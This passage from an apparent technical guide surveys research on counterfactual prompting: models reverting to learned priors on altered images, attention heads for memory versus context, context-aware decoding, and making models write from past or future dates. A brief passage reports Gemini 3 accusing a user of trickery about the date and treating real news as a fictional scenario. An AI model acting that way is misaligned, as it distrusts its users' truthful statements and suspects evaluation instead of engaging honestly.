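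Models overlooked missing parts much more often than extra ones. When the editors had removed something, such as one of a cat's four legs, models gave the default answer 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the editors had added something. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the picture alone is enough to trigger the default answer.

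### What helps, and by how much

Researchers have measured several remedies. The table gives the change in accuracy on altered items, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Tested by | Models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 | +4.3 |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 | +4.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | Alzahrani and colleagues | 4 | +3.8 |
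| Redirecting attention to the parts to count | Alzahrani and colleagues | 14 | +3.3 |
| Removing the background | Vo and colleagues | 5 | +21.1 |
| Hint that the problem contains no typing errors | Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | +1.4 to +13.1 |
| Ban on outside knowledge and assumptions | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 5 small models | +4.7 to +10.1 |

A plain warning is the simplest remedy, but it leaves most of the problem in place. The sixteen models still averaged only 53.8% on the altered pictures when they were warned. If they had failed mainly because they took the extra legs for a mistake in the picture, the warning should have helped much more. The hint about typing errors helped very little in some cases and a worthwhile amount in others, depending on its wording and the problem set.

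Blurring and redirecting attention both require someone to mark the relevant parts of the picture first. If those parts are five legs to be counted, that person already knows the answer. To redirect attention, Alzahrani and colleagues increased the weight that parts of the network gave to the marked region. They tried twelve settings and reported the best one for each model, so the 3.3-point gain is an upper estimate for this method. Because the method added nothing to the picture, the gain still implies that the models already had some of the evidence they needed and failed to use it.

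Reasoning also has mixed effects here. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. o3 wrote no reasoning in about 36% of cases. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered problems from a mathematics competition rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%. To decide when to cut the reasoning short, a user would have to know in advance which problems were altered.

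Examples in the prompt gave the largest gains for the bigger models, though the evidence conflicts. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 pictures with questions and correct answers before the test picture. The tasks covered the number of an animal's legs, its colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces and its position relative to another object. Where possible, half of the example pictures were usual and half were altered, and every answer appeared equally often, so a model could not succeed by copying the most frequent one.

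Sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures but by only 2.9 on usual ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on usual ones. These differences suggest that the examples taught the models more than the answer format, since learning the format should have helped about equally on both kinds of picture. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and shuffling the answers in their examples made little difference, which suggests that these models hardly used the examples' content.

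Vo and colleagues had also tried examples of altered pictures, such as pumas with five legs, and found that they did not help. Some reasoning models even generated text questioning whether the examples were valid. The choice of examples may explain the difference. A set that contains only five-legged animals could look like a series of mistakes or suggest that the answer is always five, whereas a mixed set shows that the answer depends on the picture. But the two studies also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

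### Why the effect is mild in one task and large in another

Wang and colleagues describe a model's answer as a mixture of several ways of answering:

P(answer given question and examples) = Σ P(answer given question and s) × P(s given question and examples).

Here s is a way of answering, such as counting the visible legs or recalling how many legs that animal usually has. The sum runs over all the ways of answering, and examples change how much weight each one gets.

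A simplified version with only these two ways shows what the test scores can reveal. Suppose a model counts in a share w of cases and counts correctly with probability q. In the remaining cases it recalls the usual number, which is always right for usual pictures and always wrong for altered ones. Its accuracy is then

- (1 − w) + wq on usual pictures, and
- wq on altered pictures.

The gap between them is 1 − w, the share of cases in which the model recalls instead of counting.

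This fits the *CounterCount* averages fairly well. The models gave the default answer for 39.1% of the altered pictures, so w is about 61%. Since they were right on 49.5%, q is about 81%. The formula then predicts 89% accuracy on the usual pictures, and the models scored 91.6%.

It can also explain why examples sometimes lower accuracy on usual pictures. Recall never fails on a usual picture, so a model that switches to imperfect counting loses a few points there. In the leg-counting task, 16 examples raised the 32B model's accuracy on altered pictures by 32.6 points but lowered it on usual ones by 7.0. Both changes would occur if the examples made the model count in a further 40% of cases and it counted correctly about 82% of the time. The 235B model's changes (+29.4 and −6.3) imply nearly the same counting accuracy.

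Examples should help little when a model counts badly, because q limits the gain. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Examples did not reliably help with plain shapes in groups of 8 to 16, which have no usual number to recall.

In the data-to-text task, by contrast, the input contains the correct answer and the model only has to repeat it. Even small models copy dates well, so w and q are both close to 1. A model solving an altered puzzle is also given the changed condition in writing, but it has to derive the answer from it over many steps, and it can revert to a familiar solution at any of them. The reasoning questions that Tighidet and colleagues asked about invented documents fall between these two cases, with a moderate drop in accuracy.

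The strength of the default probably matters as well. Nearly everyone who writes about dogs assumes they have four legs, but few documents mention the release date of a Czech album, and a model that never learned the true date cannot revert to it. When Kochelka and colleagues asked their models to classify the data as true, false or fictional, the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

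Obscure facts cannot fully explain this, though. The two largest models averaged 4.94 on data they had classified as true and 4.92 on data they had classified as false. The medium-sized models were slightly more faithful to data they had classified as false. So a model can label a statement false and still repeat it accurately, at least when the task only requires repeating it.

This distinction matters when writing a counterfactual prompt. If the altered textbook page states that the field falls with the sixth power of the distance, the model can copy the new law. If the page states only that space has seven dimensions, the model has to derive the law and has more opportunity to fall back on the inverse-square law.

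## How the prompt competes with learned expectations inside a language model

A longer version of the odds calculation for the misprinted textbook page can predict how many examples a prompt needs before a model follows an unusual condition. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) proposed such a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* and tested it on several language models. Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that favour the prompt or the remembered answer, and have tried to strengthen one or the other.

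### How many examples outweigh a strong prior

Bigelow and colleagues filled prompts with up to 128 yes/no questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. Each question came with the answer of a particular character, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then asked a new question and measured how probable the in-character answer was.

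In the misprint example, multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the evidence gave the new odds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The belief-dynamics model therefore writes L, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the character, as a sum:

L = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

- b is the logarithm of the prior odds, before any examples.
- N is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence they provide.
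- α sets how quickly further examples lose value. If α is 0, every example counts fully.
- am is the effect of activation steering, which means adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state. m is the size of the addition and a is how strongly the model responds.

The exponent 1 − α comes from earlier findings that a model's error in predicting the nth example in a prompt falls roughly as 1/n^α. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the evidence each new example adds shrinks at the same rate, so the total over N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1−α).

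If p is the probability of the in-character answer, the odds are p/(1 − p) = e^L, so

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

As L increases, p follows an S-shaped curve. Each unit added to L, called a nat, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. One nat raises p from 0.1% to only about 0.3%, but from 50% to 73%. When p is already close to 100%, another nat raises it very little.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, so b is about −6.9, and γ is 0.7 nats. If evidence adds up fully, the odds become even after 6.9/0.7, or about 10 examples. If α is 0.3, reaching even odds takes (6.9/0.7)^(1/0.7), or about 26 examples. The probabilities in this invented case are as follows.

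| Examples | Evidence adds up fully | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 52% | 3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 23% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 91% |

In the right-hand column, 40 examples would nearly always be enough, but a tester who stopped at 10 would conclude that the condition hardly works. Steering changes the number of examples needed to reach the crossover point. With α at 0.3, a vector that adds 2 nats lowers that number from 26 to 16, and one that subtracts 2 nats raises it to 38.

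Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants separately for each model and character, then compared its predictions with measurements at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. For the three smaller models, the formula also predicted the crossover points well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Llama 3.1 70B took on the characters after only a few examples.

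These correlations make the formula look better tested than it is. The researchers held out steering strengths but not prompt lengths, so this test doesn't show whether a curve fitted to 20 examples would predict the results at 100. They also fitted averages over 100 random sets of examples, and results for a single prompt may differ.

The researchers changed the model's internal state and its answers changed, which is causal evidence that steering affects them. The data also fit the idea that examples supply evidence while steering changes the prior, but they do not prove it, because the formula adds all three terms together and a shift in the answers could come from any of them. Very large steering vectors pushed the answers towards 50/50 even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

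### Attention heads for memory and context

To find where the competition occurs, researchers have mostly studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, they calculated how much its output raised the score of London relative to Warsaw. Some heads consistently raised the relative score of the capital learned in training (memory heads), and others raised that of the capital in the prompt (in-context heads).

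That calculation measures what a head contributes but does not show what would happen without it. Yu and colleagues therefore multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, which reverses and weakens its effect. The model then gave the capital from the prompt 88% of the time and the remembered one 4% of the time. This is causal evidence for only one model and one kind of question, and the researchers warned that the mechanism might not generalise.

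*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranked a model's attention heads by their estimated importance for the remembered answer and for the prompt's answer. It called the top 5% for the former "memory heads" and the top 5% for the latter "context heads". The labels suggest that each head has a fixed job, and therefore that disabling the right heads would settle the conflict.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can work against the prompt in one case and for it in another. They switched off individual heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, first with a prompt that gave the wrong capital in a single sentence, then with one that supported the same wrong answer in a fluent paragraph. Of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence case, two had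 the opposite effect when removed in the paragraph case. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

Disabling more heads did not solve the problem. With the supporting paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most effective head raised it to 0.12 and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

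Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified network of two layers, each with one attention head:

1. The first head marks each word with the word that came before it.
2. The second head can use these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. This produces the prompt's answer.
3. The same second head also stores facts, so it can produce the remembered answer as well. The stronger of the two signals wins.
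4. Removing the first head takes away the marks. The second head can no longer copy and only recalls.
5. Someone who had classed both as context heads and removed both would therefore also destroy the recall they wanted to restore.

They prove that such a network can perform both tasks and that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training can produce the second head. This shows how roles can switch, but the two-layer network is far simpler than Gemma.

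One way to control whether a model relies on its prompt or on what it learned in training is to run it twice. The first run records the outputs of selected attention heads without intervention, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. When the prompt included a misleading paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the correct answer it had learned in training 0.2% of the time without this method and 73.4% of the time with it, averaged over six kinds of fact. With different scaling, the method can instead make a model follow the prompt more closely.

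Making a model copy an answer from its prompt and making it recall one from training may not be equally easy. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered three models with one or two billion parameters. To induce copying, they needed a vector only a tenth as large as the one that restored recall. They could restore recall only by applying the vector to the words of the false answer in the prompt, and the text became less fluent. But their instructions told the models to copy from the context where possible, which may have favoured copying from the start. On one set of questions, Farahani and colleagues restored recall in up to 66% and 74% of cases in the two larger models, but induced copying in at most 34% and 46%.

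### What decides which source wins

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals test on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and added facts about athletes, books, companies and languages. The experiments changed only the prompts, so the results show the effect of those changes but not how the network produces it.

Wording made the largest difference. After a false statement and the plain question, Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital. When an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question, it favoured the remembered capital 95% of the time. "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows, so it may be evidence that the true capital comes next. In the belief-dynamics model, a change in wording like this would alter the constants, so a fit made with one wording might fail with another.

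Other changes also had large effects:

- **Supporting text.** Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage supporting it made all 31 models use the false answer more often. The pretrained version of Qwen3-8B went from 39% to 97%.
- **Repetition.** Stating the false capital twice instead of once raised its use to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. For the 2.8-billion-parameter version, the figure with one statement was only 29%.
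- **True neighbours.** When true statements about other countries' capitals stood between the false statement and the question, six of the seven Pythia models used the false capital less.
- **Unrelated text.** A paragraph about plant cells in the same place raised the use of the false capital from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral 3.

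Repeating the sentence adds no information about Poland, although it makes a misprint less likely. The plant-cell paragraph is irrelevant to the question. Effects this large suggest that the models partly copy patterns rather than only weighing evidence. The smallest Pythia model favoured London even when the prompt stated that the capital was *not* London. In the largest, adding "not" reduced London's share from 51% to 9%.

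Broader properties of models did not reliably predict how often they gave remembered answers. Larger models did so more often, partly because they had learned more of the facts. Smaller Pythia models could not name the authors in the test even without a false statement in the prompt. When the prompt gave a false capital, 17 of the 31 models were clearly more likely to stick with the remembered one for better-known countries, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were not. Post-training lowered the average share of remembered answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-trained version of Ministral 3.

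Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, and the main tests allowed only ten tokens of output, so the reasoning models had no room to reason. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer commercial models in ordinary chat format with 450 factual questions. When a single sentence contradicted the correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time.

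When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The second prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the fall. In this version, all five models in the study kept their original answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the best known. Someone who wants a counterfactual answer should therefore not ask for the usual one first in the same conversation.

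The instruction had an even larger effect. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced how often they gave the false answer from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. For these simple facts, the commercial models could mostly follow whichever source the prompt asked for.

### Amplifying the effect of the context

If a model takes too little notice of a condition, one can exaggerate whatever difference the condition makes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call this context-aware decoding. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the context and once without it. The decoder then uses

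adjusted score = (1 + λ) × score with context − λ × score without context.

The scores are logits, which become probabilities after exponentiation and scaling. λ sets the strength, and when it is 0 the model behaves normally. (The paper's symbol for λ is α, which is unrelated to the α above.) Image generators use the same formula, called classifier-free guidance.

One of the paper's tests asks for a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". Suppose that only "never" and "early" are possible, and that the instruction raises the probability of "early" from 2% to 35%. With λ = 1, each word's new weight is the square of its probability with the instruction, divided by its probability without it. The weights are 0.35²/0.02 = 6.1 for "early" and 0.65²/0.98 = 0.43 for "never", so the probability of "early" rises from 35% to 93%.

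For a choice between two single-token answers, the log-odds without context are the prior, and the shift in log-odds caused by the context is the evidence, which the decoder multiplies by 1 + λ. In the earlier example with α = 0.3, setting λ to 1 would reduce the number of examples needed from 26 to about 10. But if the model treats "seven dimensions" as a misprint and the context leaves its scores unchanged, the decoder has no effect.

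In Shi and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, completed 25.8% of altered proverbs correctly without context-aware decoding and 50.6% with it. On questions about passages in which another name replaced the true answer, its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Li and colleagues found smaller gains with Llama 3, whose average score on five tests of following the context rose from 43.4% to 51.2%. Their run-twice method averaged 66.8%. With Gemma-2b, context-aware decoding lowered the score on one of the five tests, about the history of science, from 29.9% to 16.9%.

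Context-aware decoding does most harm when the prompt mentions something not meant as a condition. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) added passages that contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a nearby year, but did not settle the question. One question asked when the United States normalised relations with China (1 January 1979), and the passage mentioned an announcement in 1978. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.4% of such questions correctly without the passages, 36.2% with them, and only 11.4% with the passages and context-aware decoding. The prompt told the model to use only the passage, so some of these errors may come from following that instruction. Still, the decoder amplifies stray details as well as deliberate premises because it cannot distinguish between them.

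Tao and Agrawal obtained better results by choosing between the scores with and without context at each token. Their method ignores the context if the two sets of probabilities are similar and the model is confident without the context. Otherwise it uses the scores with context, unless those leave the model uncertain, in which case it amplifies the difference between the two sets. This amplification was used for 1% to 2% of tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 66.0% on the misleading passages. On questions that the model answered incorrectly without a passage, it scored 64.1% when given a helpful one, compared with 51.9% for ordinary decoding.

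The researchers chose the thresholds on questions from the same collection, which probably inflates these results, although the same thresholds also worked on two other models. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that context-aware decoding also doubles the computation, because it runs the model twice for each token. Neither method works through a commercial service that hides the model's scores, so users of such services have to strengthen the condition in the prompt.

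## Making a model write from a past or future date

A date takes only a few tokens to state, but it should change much of the text that follows, including which events it can describe as past and which words it can use. Some users set a future date to get a forecast. Others set a past date, for example to test a model's predictions on old events without letting it use the outcomes.

### Future dates

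Suppose a prompt contains the masthead of a newspaper dated 3 March 2050. A model could predict how the world will develop and write what such a newspaper would print, or it could write what a present-day author would invent for one. In the second case, the model simulates a present in which someone has made up the page, which Hubinger and colleagues call a counterfactual present. Their best guess in 2023 was that models mostly did this.

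Any training document dated after the data were collected must be fiction, a forecast or a mistake, so an invented newspaper may be the most accurate continuation of a prompt with a future date. However, the data span many years and a model can't reliably infer when collection stopped, so Hubinger and colleagues thought a model might treat a later date as genuine.

In one experiment, researchers asked text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often labelled an article inauthentic when the date was after 2022, even if it had accepted the same article with an earlier date and the text contained no other clue to the year. But its answers were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York dated July, and a report of Democrats' success in the midterm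 elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms.

These trials were informal and have no published counts. The model accepted snow in July, so it was not comparing the date with the content very carefully, and its rejection of later dates is weak evidence that it had inferred anything about where the articles came from. The team also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present, even when told to write from a future date.

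van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, turned this kind of observation into a measurement. They asked models for the current year directly, and also had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, while "will" treats it as future. The first year for which present and future forms are more probable than past ones is the current year that the model's grammar implies.

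The researchers then put a sentence giving the current year into the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) and tested 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, had learned during post-training to use such a sentence. It stated the target year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. When told the year was 2050, it could therefore give the right year and still write about 2040 as the future.

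Larger models did somewhat better, though not consistently. Qwen3.5-9B stated every target year correctly, but its tenses matched only 1.1% of them, compared with 53.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Near misses count as failures in these figures, so they may understate the larger models' performance. Changing the training data also had limited success. The researchers added a constant to every year in OLMo2-1B's post-training data. With a target of 2041, the model's tenses implied that the year was 2040, but with a target of 2223, they still implied 2022.

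For a model with old training data, today's date is also a future date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early test in which Gemini 3, whose pre-training data ended in 2024, accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trying to trick it when he said it was 2025. The model accepted the date only after it gained access to live information. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter post, reports that the model's reasoning treated nonfiction about recent events as "a purely fictional scenario". Hubinger and colleagues suspected GPT-3.5 of making the same inference, but Gemini 3 made it about a correct date.

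Setting a date can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. Many chat systems insert the current date into the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) varied this date for six open models on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Switching from one date to another within 2024–2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, although overall accuracy moved by only about two points. Changing the date by one day affected 4.3%. A paired test should therefore use the same system-prompt date in both versions, unless the date is the condition being tested.

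Distant dates lowered accuracy more in some models. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions fell by 36.5 points with a date in the year 3846. Zahran and colleagues found this date by searching for the dates that changed the model's output most, so it is close to a worst case. They attribute most of the losses in the two Llama models to refusals. The other four models had no statistically significant loss.

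None of this measures how well a model can forecast. In 2026 contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI systems did about as well as expert human forecasters. To answer a forecasting question, a model estimates from today's viewpoint how likely an event is, so it doesn't have to treat an invented date as real. It could give accurate probabilities for events in 2030 and still write a 2030 newspaper as a present-day author would.

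### Past dates and knowledge of what came next

Researchers testing a forecasting method on past events have to keep the model from using the outcomes. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019. They told it to consider only information up to the call and to predict the company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers with this instruction and 12.2% without it, so the instruction removed less than half of these obvious leaks.

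Other leaks are harder to detect, because an answer that mentions supply chains could reflect either good judgement or knowledge of the pandemic. Sarkar and Vafa therefore also tested very close elections to the US House of Representatives, which political scientists treat as unpredictable. The model picked the winner from the candidates' biographies 70% to 80% of the time, even when told to use only information from before election day. Removing names from the prompt does not reliably prevent leaks, since GPT-4 could still identify 70% of the companies from earnings calls after their names were removed.

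*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares this kind of prompted ignorance with real ignorance. It put 470 Metaculus questions to nine models and told them to use only knowledge from before a set date. If the instruction worked, a model should do equally well on events before and after its training data ended. The paper concludes that the instruction does not work. Sarkar and Vafa point out that a difference between the two periods is not conclusive by itself, because one period may have been harder to predict. Their tests avoid this problem by looking for words and results that nobody could have predicted.

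How well an instruction works depends on whether the question asks for the later knowledge directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and tested them on three sets of questions:

- **Facts.** The model has to name the US president as of 2022, for instance. The instruction succeeded on about 82.5% of 675 questions.
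- **Word meanings.** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70.0% on 303 words.
- **Consequences of later events.** With a cutoff of 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 has not happened yet. The success rate was only about 19.2% on 689 questions.

The second figure probably overstates how often the instruction worked. An answer counted as a success if the instruction moved it at all closer to the old meaning, so random variation alone would produce a success about half the time.

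The third set is harder because the prompt never mentions the pandemic, so the model has to work out that the answer it remembers depends on the pandemic. Models trained to reason did much better on this set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%.

### Wording a knowledge cutoff

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, compared two ways of setting the same cutoff date: a viewpoint, such as "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and an explicit restriction, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". Models consistently leaked less information from after the cutoff with the explicit restriction. Placing the restriction before the question worked better than placing it after.

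Ding and colleagues conclude that models respond to surface wording and have no stable grasp of a cutoff. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Someone who asks a model to assume a date might still want the true answer, while an explicit ban on later information is clear. A model told only to assume a date must also infer that ban. Neither point explains why the position of the instruction matters.

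Newer commercial models still leak under such prompts. In one test, models had to give the exact date of an unexpected event after the cutoff, so any correct answer was a leak. When the cutoff was one day before the event, GPT-5.4 gave the correct date 49.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 48.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.0%. With a cutoff 30 days before the event, the figures were 7.2%, 5.2% and 40.5%. When the models wrote encyclopedia-style claims about a topic, 13% to 17% of the claims relied on information from after the cutoff.

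Ding and colleagues then trained two small Qwen models to criticise answers that broke a cutoff. In the 7-billion-parameter model, leaks on the date questions fell from 76.8% to 0.8%. But "I don't know" was always an acceptable answer to these questions, so part of the drop may come from the model giving that answer more often. The encyclopedia test is more informative because it also measures accuracy. Leaks on that test fell much less, from 21.8% to 14.0%, but accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%.

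Users who cannot train a model can prompt it to write a short statement before it answers. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two such prompts. Self-Recall has the model restate its cutoff in one sentence. Question-Recall has it write one sentence of relevant facts with their years, using only information available at the cutoff. The table shows how often three models chose the right answer to questions about the consequences of later events.

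| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Prompting GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. A sentence such as "the pandemic delayed the Games to 2021" then makes the model more likely to answer 2021, whereas restating the cutoff makes it less likely to. R1 and o3 still did well, possibly because models trained to reason use their reasoning differently from a model that is only prompted to think step by step.

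Success rates from different studies are not comparable, even when the studies share questions. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* reported 14.4% for GPT-4o with one of its two cutoff instructions. Asai and colleagues used the same instruction and got 56.7% on the same measure, which counts any change from the model's usual answer as a success. However, they kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, and offered several options instead of two. Differences between prompts within one study are better evidence.

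Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The model answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the instruction alone and 89.5% with both recall steps added. Step-by-step prompting also helped (82.2%), so it is not always harmful. The correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that made the model answer "no" more often would also have raised the score. Asking about events from before the cutoff would show whether this happened.

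### Models trained only on old text

A model cannot reveal later events if its training data never mentioned them. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from digitised books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial notes. They also used old text to build a new tokenizer, which splits text into word fragments.

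Modern knowledge can also enter when developers train this base model to be an assistant, because they usually write the example answers themselves or generate them with a modern model. Luo and colleagues instead built each answer from a passage published before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge.

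They tested TypewriterLM's cutoff in two ways, using events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. The first test measures surprise, the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode a description of an event and its year. Less probable text needs more bits. The base model needed 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, whereas Llama 3.1 8B's scores stayed about level across event years. This shows that later events are less familiar to TypewriterLM overall, but an average can hide individual leaks.

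The second test asked the model to explain an event and give its year. A correct answer shows knowledge if the event happened before the cutoff, and a leak of later information if it happened after. One instruction-trained version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct further details for 6.2% of 576 earlier events and 0.1% (about one) of 1,168 later events. Counting answers with any correct detail, even without the right year, raised the figures to 20.3% and 0.6%.

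These leak rates are low partly because the model can explain so few events from any period. If it can explain only 6% of the events its training data should cover, it would probably also fail to explain most later events that had leaked into the data. The comparison still shows that the model does far worse on events after 1913, but it doesn't show that the training data contain nothing from after that year.

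Some later text still got into the training data. The instruction-trained model correctly said that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to likely sources in long-running series. The library's records can date every volume of a series by the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882 and the *Journal of the House of Representatives* in 1789, so volumes published much later passed the filter.

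Even with careful dating, old text can carry later information if later events determined which documents survived, as Sarkar and Vafa note. In their example, a model trained on news about companies that stayed in business would be too optimistic about small firms. A library's choice of which books to keep could similarly bias a historical model.

### Choosing a model or a prompt

For a viewpoint from the last few years, the safest choice is a model released before the date in question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that training data can extend a few months past the stated cutoff, so the release date is the safer limit. Even that fails if the developer later adds new information to the system prompt. Asking the model for its cutoff is not a reliable alternative. For Claude Sonnet 4, a table in *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as Anthropic's stated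 cutoff but April 2024 as the model's own answer. The drawback of choosing a model by release date is that older models are usually weaker.

TypewriterLM, a historical model with a viewpoint from before the First World War, is much less capable than Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. It answered 43.3% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for Qwen. On a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday situations, it scored 36.1% and Qwen scored 65.9%. Part of that second gap comes from the test's modern language. When the researchers rewrote some items in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen's fell to 54.0%. TypewriterLM also mostly reflects American and British books.

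Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, is a more capable alternative. It gave complete answers about 34.5% of events before its cutoff and showed at least some knowledge of 0.9% of those after it. However, its post-training used feedback from modern AI models, which may have given it modern habits of expression that a test of its knowledge of events would not detect.

Prompting a current model is the cheapest option and gives the most fluent text. It suits fiction or teaching, where a reader can correct an occasional anachronism. Explicitly banning later knowledge at the start of the prompt, then asking the model to restate the cutoff, should reduce anachronisms. The user can then search the output for words and events from after the date, but finding none does not show that the model ignored what it knew about later events. Prompting is therefore a poor way to measure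 how well a model would have predicted those events.

*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, points out that a passage can avoid modern words and still sound like a language model, so style needs a separate check. The paper describes a trained detector that separated authentic old passages from imitations with 88% accuracy, but advises against giving the detector's score much weight because fine-tuning a model seems to improve that score fairly easily.

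None of these choices produces a genuine text from the future. Developers could train a model on documents in date order or with date tags, as Hubinger and colleagues propose, but an ordinary user can change only the prompt. The user can first ask for a forecast, choose which predictions to adopt, and state them as facts when asking for the 2050 newspaper. The model then has to infer less from the date alone, but the newspaper is only as good as the forecast, and its verb tenses may still need correcting.

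## Unusual personas and opinions, and how models slip out of them

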